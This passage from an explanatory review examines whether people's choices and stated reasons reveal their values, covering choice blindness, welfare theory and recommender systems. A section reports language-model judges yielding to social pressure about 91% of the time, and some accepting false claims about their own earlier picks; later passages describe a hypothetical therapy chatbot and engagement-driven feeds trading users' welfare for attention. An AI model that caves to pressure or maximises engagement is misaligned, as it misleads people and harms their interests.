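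For one reward model, this training raised the share of suggestions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o, which received no such training, scored 36%. Although more than half of the trained explainer's suggestions still failed at least one test, they exposed some flaws in the reward models, such as rewarding padding or a grander style. Further training against these flaws raised one model's score on a test of such flaws from 70% to 79%, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76%.

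These explanations describe only the reward model, and no people took part in the study. An explanation can be accurate even if the model has learned the wrong values from the people who trained it. Researchers also can't easily run the same test on people, who may remember the first version of an answer when they see the second.

### Prediction, transfer and service

True reasons can improve prediction if the training method requires the stated reason to explain the choice. The evidence is strongest where the choices alone fit two explanations, as with the red boxes. Evidence that reasons help a learner handle a new task is weaker and comes mainly from one simulated robot task, where accuracy rose from 55% to 66% when the learner was given reasons written by a program.

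We still don't know whether systems that learn from people's reasons serve them better. Bell and colleagues' participants read lists of principles, and Nayak and colleagues' raters judged recordings of a robot without working with it themselves. Blair and colleagues measured how well their system predicted people's labels, not their satisfaction with the resulting agent. A more direct test would give people two assistants for a few months, only one of which had learned from their reasons, and compare how well each helped them.

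Better prediction could even make some people worse off. Suppose the reluctant smoker explains that they buy cigarettes when work has been stressful. A system given that reason could predict their next purchase more accurately, and a shop could use the prediction to send them a discount on cigarettes after a stressful day.

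## Can people report their own reasons accurately?

The reluctant smoker who blames a stressful day for buying cigarettes may be wrong about the cause. The purchases may instead follow the days when a certain colleague suggests a break. People make mistakes like this even about simple choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn argue that many such failures occur because much of the mind, including the processes behind people's attitudes, is inaccessible to consciousness.

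A stated reason can mislead a learner even when the person has the cause right. Asking for the reason may change the preference, which can make the person's picks unreliable too. Or the person may have had no settled preference to explain, in which case a learner gains little from either the pick or the reason. If people only get the cause wrong, their picks are still good data.

### Defending the option they rejected

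The stockings experiment shows that position affected the group, but it can't show that any one person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect false explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

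People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Even counting swaps they reported later, they noticed no more than 26%. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. In most of the other cases, people explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness.

Some of these explanations could not have been true, such as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others clearly came from the original choice, such as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to link to either face.

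Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for choices that nobody had swapped, so a learner could not filter out invented reasons by their tone. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation of this result, that people normally invent their reasons. The experiment doesn't establish that, because true and invented explanations can sound alike.

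### When the swap changes the next choice

The swaps also affected people's later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between the faces in 15 pairs twice, with swaps only in the first round. For pairs without a swap, they chose the same face again 93% of the time. This fell to 57% after a swap, and to 44% if they hadn't noticed it, so after most unnoticed swaps they chose the face they had first rejected.

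People who noticed a swap kept their original choice 82.5% of the time, but they may have had stronger preferences to begin with. The comparison between 93% and 57% is more reliable, because the experimenters chose at random which pairs to swap.

A longer look at the rejected face might also have made people like it more. To check this, the researchers had 20 people look at the rejected face for ten seconds, without pretending they had chosen it. These people chose their original face again 78% of the time, compared with 62% for another 20 people who had experienced swaps. The extra viewing time may have had some effect, but it can't explain the whole change.

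The experiment doesn't separate the effect of believing one chose a face from the effect of explaining the choice, and either could cause problems in a training set. An annotator who accidentally clicks on the wrong answer and then has to justify it may come to prefer it. Conversely, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences.

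### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu tested choice blindness in the task that chatbot developers give their annotators. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each. They then explained ten of their picks, each on a new page that showed a single answer. For four of the ten, that was the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection.

People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One person had picked an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

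The content of the explanations is less alarming than the 91%.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 9% |
| The answer the person had really picked | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21% |
| Nothing specific enough to trace | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the swapped answer. Many more described the answer the person had originally picked, so these people had kept some memory of what they liked about it. Some may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, and paid annotators have little reason to argue with a website. (Language models sorted the explanations, with manual checks.)

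The swaps happened after people had clicked. Ordinary annotation records the click, so choice blindness would not by itself put a false label into the data. It threatens the rationale more, because the annotator writes that afterwards. Professional platforms often keep both answers on screen, and Wu acknowledges that annotators there might notice more swaps.

Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is more direct evidence that the labels are unreliable, although people with firm preferences can also disagree with each other.

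### AI judges and corrupted labels

Some developers use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. After each model picked an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

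The models could check the statement against their own explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them initially give a choice without an explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. The abstract reports a rise to "over 50%", but that figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the false statement.

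Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had picked, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91% across thirteen models. Wu left out the other two because of a coding error. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

To see how much false labels matter, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and when 33% were reversed for one about 23 times larger. Yet with 30% reversed, the small model's accuracy was only 4.5 percentage points lower than with none reversed. Wu concludes that developers who monitor accuracy would not notice the damage.

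But a smaller gap does less harm than Wu suggests. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which gives a gap of about 2.2, as with the smokers' purchases. If 16% of the labels are reversed, A wins only 77% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.16 \approx 0.77$$

The gap shrinks to about 1.2, but A is still ahead. Random errors weaken the signal without changing which answer is better, and this would explain why accuracy fell so little.

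Label errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close calls than when they are random. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were hardest to tell apart, the small model disagreed with the same model trained without reversals on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the reversals were random. This is a worst case, because Wu reversed all of these close calls, while confused annotators would get about half of them wrong.

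### When the question changes the answer

In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave their reasons after choosing. Giving reasons first can change what people choose. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, and their ratings agreed less with trained experts' ratings than the other students' did. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't.

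In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Again, those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. So did students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike.

The jam result may partly reflect poor memory. The MIT Press Reader points out that most students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they had to remember each taste. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few students to settle the matter.

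A more basic objection is that people may reasonably disagree with experts about jam. Wilson raised this too, and a later experiment used people's own satisfaction as the standard. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then privately chose a poster to take home.

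Of the women who hadn't analysed their reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. When the researchers phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to explain the appeal of a cat joke than that of a Monet. They suggest that the women adopted the opinion implied by the reasons they gave, then went back to their usual taste once the poster was on the wall. The researchers also report that, in earlier work, the attitudes people expressed after analysing their reasons predicted their later behaviour poorly.

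The women's reasons matched their ratings almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.93, partly because the reasons had shaped the ratings. A developer checking whether the rationales in this dataset explained the choices would have seen a strong result and could have missed this influence. Recording the pick before asking for the reason avoids the problem within a single comparison, but the reason may still influence the person's next pick. It would be safer to collect rationales for only some comparisons and check whether people choose differently in the rest.

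### Was there a preference to report?

People in choice blindness experiments often preferred one face to the other. When nobody had interfered, they chose the same face again 93% of the time, which they could not have done by choosing at random. But even a real preference can change when someone has apparently good evidence that they chose otherwise.

In other cases the preference may be missing. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides annotators' answers into four kinds. A "non-attitude" comes from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. A "constructed preference" is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment, so it changes with the wording or context. A "measurement artifact" comes from a problem with the task, such as an annotator misreading it. The rest are genuine preferences.

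Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in PRISM, the project whose survey Bell and colleagues used. PRISM also asked people to score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person scored identical answers to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't fully settled.

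These are shares of the inconsistent answers, so they do not imply that 57% of all annotations are meaningless. The classification also depended on whether the content seemed to give people anything to have a preference about, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistent scores for generic content, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows how much wording matters. 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating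 boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. That person may have been reacting to surface wording, though "maximise power output" could also suggest a more legitimate purpose.

In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent annotators would remove a more permissive point of view along with the noise, with no easy way to separate them. The less consistent half of annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

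### Moral choices that shift between sessions

People may also be inconsistent because they change their minds for good reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, an AAAI conference paper, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how long they had waited. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up twice in every session.

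When a scenario was repeated, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. They were least consistent on the scenarios with more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their usual answer about 34 to 38% of the time. Most people therefore leaned toward one answer even in the hard cases, but asking each person only once would often have failed to show which one.

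Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to see whether their way of deciding had changed. Some people came to rely on fewer features over time, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each one. When the researchers trained neural networks to predict individuals' choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their way of deciding than for people who were stable in both.

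Someone who starts to consider fewer features may have worked out what matters most, or may just be tired. A developer would want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these cases using choices alone, even over several sessions, and call for data about people's reasoning. Rationales are therefore most needed when preferences are unstable, but that is also when people are likely to find it hardest to give accurate ones.

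### Reasons that justify without causing

A stated reason can show what someone values even if it didn't cause their choice. Suppose someone picks the stockings on the right and says the knit is finer. They are wrong about both the knit and why they chose. But they may well care about fine knit, and if so, an assistant that later buys stockings for them should look for it.

Whether the mistake matters depends on what the learner does with the rationale. The learner needs the cause, which is position, if it is predicting which pair the next customer will take from the same table, but it needs the standards a person would stand by if it is shopping on their behalf. A training method such as ReCouPLe, which pushes the stated reason to account for the preference, would push the learner to score the right-hand pair higher for its knit, although all four pairs are the same. It would be safer to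 record "wants fine knit" as a separate claim about the person and test it on new stockings.

Some justifications would fail such a test. If someone praises dark hair while holding a photograph of a dark-haired woman, but would have praised fair hair while holding the other photograph, neither remark expresses a standard they hold. A sincere standard can also be a bad guide, as it was for the women who took home the cat posters. A learner can detect the first problem by checking whether people apply the same reason when the options change. Detecting the second requires asking people later whether they are happy with what they got.

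### Familiar and important matters

Most of these experiments used choices that people had little reason to care about. A commentary on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) similarly criticises research on moral judgement for drawing conclusions about ordinary moral decisions from the reasons people give afterwards in hard or marginal cases.

Some evidence suggests that people do better with what they know and care about. Wu cites experiments in which people immediately noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their moral and political views, compared with 13% for faces. In the poster study, analysing reasons changed ratings mainly among women who had taken few art courses. But people still missed at least half of the swaps involving their moral views, and Johansson and colleagues report that a week before a national election, a similar trick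 strongly influenced how people intended to vote.

None of these studies asked people to explain a decision they had lived with for years. The reluctant smoker has had many chances to notice what comes before each purchase, and may know more about it than a volunteer knows about a stranger's face. This is worth testing, for instance by comparing smokers' explanations with a diary of when they smoke.

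The number of plausible reasons also matters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people can easily explain why they like a can opener, because there are few reasons to like one and the obvious ones are probably right. Choosing a box for toys "because it's bigger" is a similar case. Someone explaining why one chatbot answer seemed more respectful than another has many more reasons to choose from, and is more likely to pick one that sounds right but isn't.

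## Does a choice show what is good for the person who makes it?

Someone can report their reasons accurately and still have chosen something that is bad for them. This matters little when economists use revealed preferences to forecast sales, because a packet of cigarettes counts as a sale even if it harms the smoker. But it matters when they use revealed preferences to measure welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. If commuters switch from driving to a new bus, an economist may conclude that the bus has made them better off. An AI assistant that tries to help people by giving them more of what they chose before relies on the same inference.

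### The case for trusting choices

People usually know more about their own lives than an official or a programmer does, and they have to live with the results of choosing badly. They also have to give something up when they choose, which they don't have to do just to say that they love opera.

Another argument is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, so other people should defer to their judgment. That is a reason to let the contented smoker buy cigarettes, but it doesn't show that cigarettes are good for the smoker, since people may be entitled to make choices that harm them.

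In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend an economics that uses only choices as evidence. They argue that if a theory about what goes on in people's minds predicts new choices, economists can test it on choices, and if it predicts none, it adds nothing to economics. For use in economics, they also define "welfare" so that a change raises someone's welfare if the person would choose it. They don't offer this definition as an account of happiness.

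By that definition, every packet the reluctant smoker buys raises their welfare. The definition may suit an economist who wants to explain why a market survives, because people act on what they would choose. It is no use to a developer who wants to know whether an assistant that orders cigarettes is helping the smoker, because it counts the order as help regardless of how smoking affects the smoker's life.

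### What makes a life go well?

Philosophers have proposed four main theories of welfare, and each connects choices to welfare differently.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. If they are right, a choice is good evidence of welfare only when people can predict what they will enjoy. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

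On another theory, people are better off when they get what they actually want. This links choices to welfare most closely, but it also counts wants that seem irrelevant to a person's welfare. In Derek Parfit's example, a traveller meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes she recovers. She does, but the traveller never hears of it. The traveller's wish has come true, but it is hard to see how the traveller's own life has gone better. People may also want very little because they have never had the chance of more.

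Other philosophers count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, were calm and reasoned without error. This theory explains why cigarettes are bad for the misinformed smoker, who would quit after learning the truth. But a learner can observe only the desires people have now, so it would have to infer what they would want in a situation they have never been in.

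Objective theories list things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge and friendship. All three smokers are damaging their health, so on this view smoking harms each of them in at least one way, even the contented one. Critics object that these theories can imply that someone who has happily chosen to live alone has a life that is going badly for lack of friends.

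### Choosing what is worse for oneself

None of these theories implies that every choice is a sign of the chooser's welfare, because people sometimes choose for someone else's sake. Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of doing this in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977). Sympathy is concern for others that affects one's own welfare. If the thought of torture makes someone feel sick, they are better off when the torture stops. Commitment means choosing something one expects to be worse for oneself than another available option, for instance because it seems right. If someone feels no worse for knowing about torture but gives up their evenings to campaign against it, they are acting from commitment.

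In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One boy lets his friend choose first, then gets angry when the friend takes the large apple. The friend asks which apple the boy would have taken, and the boy says the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" the friend asks, because the boy got the small one anyway. If the boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would enjoy his friend's pleasure in the large one, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners and would rather have eaten the large one.

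The same choice of apple could be best for the person who makes it or a sacrifice, depending on his motive. Sen complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's choices, interests and welfare, as if these could never differ.

### Preferences as evidence

If people can choose what is not good for them, we need another reason to give them what they prefer. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that the best reason is that preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. When they are not, there is little reason to satisfy them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman also rejects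 defining preferences by choices or by self-interest, which would hide both problems.

A value learner can therefore infer what is good for a person from a choice only if it also has information about the person's motive and beliefs. The campaigner is not acting out of self-interest and the misinformed smoker lacks accurate information, while the contented smoker is both self-interested and informed.

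Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare. This requires a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on preferences, just as checking a thermometer requires something other than its own readings. In the poster experiment, the women chose for themselves and could see what they were getting, but those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied weeks later. So self-interest and information may not be enough to make preferences reliable evidence, at least if satisfaction is a fair measure of how the choice turned out.

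*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) defends the stronger view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. On that view, nobody has to prove that informed preferences are reliable evidence of welfare, because satisfying them is what welfare is. An assistant would often act the same way under either view. The views differ when a well-informed person gets what they wanted for themselves and seems no better off. Hausman can say that the preference was misleading evidence, while a defender of the stronger view has to say either that the person did benefit or that they were not fully informed.

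### A knock at the door

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used a door-to-door fundraising experiment to measure how much motive matters. Someone who gives $10 to a stranger at the door may like giving, or may only dislike saying no. The gift looks the same either way, but only the person who likes giving is glad the stranger came.

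Between April and October 2008, fundraisers called at 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-liked local children's hospital or a little-known research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. A warning should make people more likely to be in if they mostly enjoy giving, and more likely to avoid the fundraiser if they mostly give under pressure.

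Some households hid when they received a flyer. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce the number of gifts, perhaps because some keen donors stayed in while some reluctant ones went out. The flyer with the box reduced the number by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Almost all the lost gifts were $10 or less.

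DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations. People might support the charity but dislike talking to strangers. In that case, some of those who avoided the visit should have donated by post or online, but only one household did. The flyers might also have made the charities look disreputable, but that should have put off large donors as well as small ones.

To put a value on the visits, they also offered other households up to $10 to complete a survey, which showed how much money it takes to change whether people are at home. They then fitted a model to all the data. In a simplified form, the value of a visit to someone who opens the door and gives $g$ dollars is

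$$U(g) = a \ln\frac{\Gamma + g}{\Gamma} - g - S\,\max(10 - g,\ 0)$$

The first term is the satisfaction of giving, which grows with the person's altruism $a$ and levels off at a rate set by $\Gamma$. The second is the money given. The third is social pressure, which subtracts $S$ for every dollar by which the gift falls short of $10. A value of zero means the person is as well off as if nobody had come. For the hospital, the researchers estimated $\Gamma$ at 10.6 and $S$ at 0.375, which gives the following results.

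| Gift | Value of the visit to the person |
|---|---|
| Nothing, from someone with no altruism | −$3.75 |
| $5 | −$3.11 |
| $10, from the least altruistic people who give that much | −$1.45 |
| $10, from the most altruistic people who give that much | +$3.69 |
| $20 | +$12.44 |

The person who gives $5 has chosen sensibly, because refusing would have felt as bad as losing $3.75. The choice shows that giving was better for them than refusing in person, but not that it was better than having no visitor, which was not one of the options. Of two people who both give $10, one may be better off because of the visit and the other worse off, so the size of the gift alone can't show whether the visit was good for the giver.

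DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half of all donors were glad of the visit. Averaged over every household, including those where nobody answered, a visit for the hospital cost the household $1.10 in welfare and raised only $0.24 after paying the fundraiser. A visit for the other charity cost the household $0.44, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. The hospital did more harm because people liked it better and found it harder to refuse. With the box on the flyer, the estimated loss from the hospital's campaign fell to $0.56 per household, and the hospital's net income rose slightly.

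The researchers inferred people's motives without having to ask about them, using another choice, whether to be at home, which people made with no fundraiser watching. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept all of this as ordinary economics. But the welfare estimates also require an assumption about which choice shows what is good for the person. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that if someone enjoys giving during a friendly conversation but not while reading a flyer, their method uses the preferences the person had while reading the flyer.

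### The smart pantry

Recommendation algorithms make the same inference about millions of people at once. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes an imaginary pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to limit the habit by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner finishes these quickly, the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to, even though the pantry's manufacturer has no interest in selling snacks and only wants a satisfied customer.

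The pantry is good at predicting what its owner will eat, but its goal depends on a mental state that nobody has measured and that must be inferred from behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew record only how long a sound takes to return, and need physics to convert that time into a distance. Inferring preferences from what someone eats similarly requires psychology, and more data about eating won't replace it.

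The problem also affects systems that imitate experts. A hospital that trains an algorithm on radiologists' diagnoses wants their expertise, but the diagnoses include their mistakes, which some studies suggest are as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. An algorithm that predicted the diagnoses perfectly would reproduce those mistakes.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading an article to the end, and asking a small sample of people what they wanted. They don't claim that this would recover mental states exactly. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while teenage athletes mostly don't, the pantry could apply that pattern to owners who never took the survey. Even if the pantry learned only that choosing Doritos may not show what is good for its owner,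 it could stop ordering larger bags.

They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their target is therefore a better-considered choice, and we would still need something like Hausman's conditions to call that choice the person's welfare.

### Longer sessions, happier users?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can go wrong. It models a user as having a deliberate side and an impulsive side. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app. After each video, there is a probability $q$ that the deliberate side still wants another, and a probability $p$ that the impulsive side moves on to the next one before the deliberate side can object.

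The user then watches on average $1/(1-q)$ videos they want and $p/(1-p)$ more that they don't. If a wanted video is worth $v$ and the time for any video is worth $w$, the expected value of a visit is

$$\frac{v - w}{1 - q} - \frac{w\,p}{1 - p}$$

Suppose $v$ is 2 and $w$ is 1.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
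| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that measures only average viewing can't distinguish the second row from the third. Both changes raise the average from 6 videos to 9, but one nearly doubles the value of a visit and the other cuts it by three quarters. In the last row, a visit would last 14 videos on average, but the user foresees this and stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some heavy users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. Until then, the platform's figures would have kept improving.

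The model measures what a visit is worth by the preferences of the user's deliberate side. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they adopt this perspective, and nothing in the model justifies it. Someone who enjoys all the "unwanted" videos might be better off for watching them by a hedonist's standards.

### Training the algorithm by saying no

Users can also try to teach a platform what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines what this would take for a user who is partly impulsive. In this model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive side decides how long to continue. The platform recommends whatever it predicts will hold people longest.

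One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music at work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a session of calm music is worth 10 to this person and a session of the singer is worth 8, though the singer holds their attention for twice as long. If too few users want calm music to change what the platform plays by default, the only way to get it is to refuse the singer. That means giving up 8 now in order to gain 2 in each later session. The sacrifice takes four more sessions to pay off, so the user has to look more than five sessions ahead, counting the one they gave up. In general, with $r_c$ for the value of calm music and $r_s$ for the value of the singer, the required horizon is

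$$\frac{r_c}{r_c - r_s}$$

If the singer were worth 9.5, the user would have to look more than 20 sessions ahead to reject the singer. Users with less foresight accept the singer every time, so the platform keeps playing what suits it.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If a press lowers the user's utility by 1, they can press it and still play the singer half the time, which reduces the required horizon in the example from 5 sessions to 3.5. The nuisance makes the signal believable, because users who really want the singer have no reason to put up with it.

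The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves, so it can't supply realistic numbers of sessions. But it shows another way to misread a choice. The worker refuses songs worth 8 to them to influence what comes next, and a learner that treated the refusal as a sign of taste would conclude that the worker dislikes the singer. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that offers constant reassurance may keep people talking for longer while delaying their progress, and a developer who counted long conversations as successes would not notice the delay.

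### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether the tweets Twitter chooses to show its users match what those users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each of them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

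People rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the plain list, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the plain list's political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. What held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted, especially for political tweets.

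The algorithm's tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and people felt worse about that side after reading them. They also reported feeling more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness than after reading the plain list. To judge whether the algorithm's tweets were good for people, a hedonist would have to weigh the extra happiness against the extra anger, sadness and anxiety, and couldn't do that from what people said they wanted to see.

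Milli and colleagues then built each person a third list from the tweets they had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The new list contained less hostility towards the person's own side, but almost as much towards the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

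### Can we trust stated wishes instead?

What people choose can be better for them than what they say they want. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues describe Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Morewedge and colleagues take the lists to express what would be more rewarding in the long run. But someone who adds a four-hour documentary may be expressing a hope about the sort of person they are, and after a hard day at work a comedy may be better for them. Morewedge and colleagues also don't want stated preferences to replace behaviour altogether, but their reason is that people often cannot explain their own preferences.

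Stated wishes can be insincere as well as aspirational. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked people how much they had given to charity over the past year, excluding gifts made at the door, by phone or by post, the average answer was $2,063. It fell to $295 when the researchers capped each answer at $1,000, because a few people had reported very large sums, including one of $50,000 and one of $60,000. The researchers suggest that these figures could be errors or boasts. The same doubt applies to a study of Facebook that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. The news feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users told researchers that they valued those posts just as much. The users may have been sincere or may have given the answer they knew sounded better.

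A stated wish therefore has to pass Hausman's tests too. We can ask whether the person was speaking about their own good or trying to make an impression, and whether they knew what getting their wish would be like. A choice shows that the person was willing to give something up, which a survey answer doesn't. But in a survey, we can ask people about options they were never offered, such as having no fundraiser come to the door.

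Choices and statements tend to go wrong for different reasons, so a learner can be more confident when they agree. When they disagree, the learner can look at what happens after the person gets what they chose or what they said they wanted. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported feeling better, and they used Facebook 22% less once they were free to return. Their reports and their later choices both suggested that they had been using it more than was good for them. A film service could run a similar test by giving some users the documentaries they had saved to their watch lists and asking them the next morning whether they were glad they had watched.

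## Which desires count when people disown some of their own?

The reluctant smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one. A learner that asked good questions could discover both desires but would still have to decide how much each should count. In the 1970s, philosophers found a problem with the obvious rule, which is to count the desires people approve of and ignore the ones they disown. The same problem affects the methods AI researchers have since proposed.

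### The unwilling addict

The distinction behind the rule comes from a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire. A second-order desire, which is a kind of meta-preference, is a desire to have or not to have some other desire.

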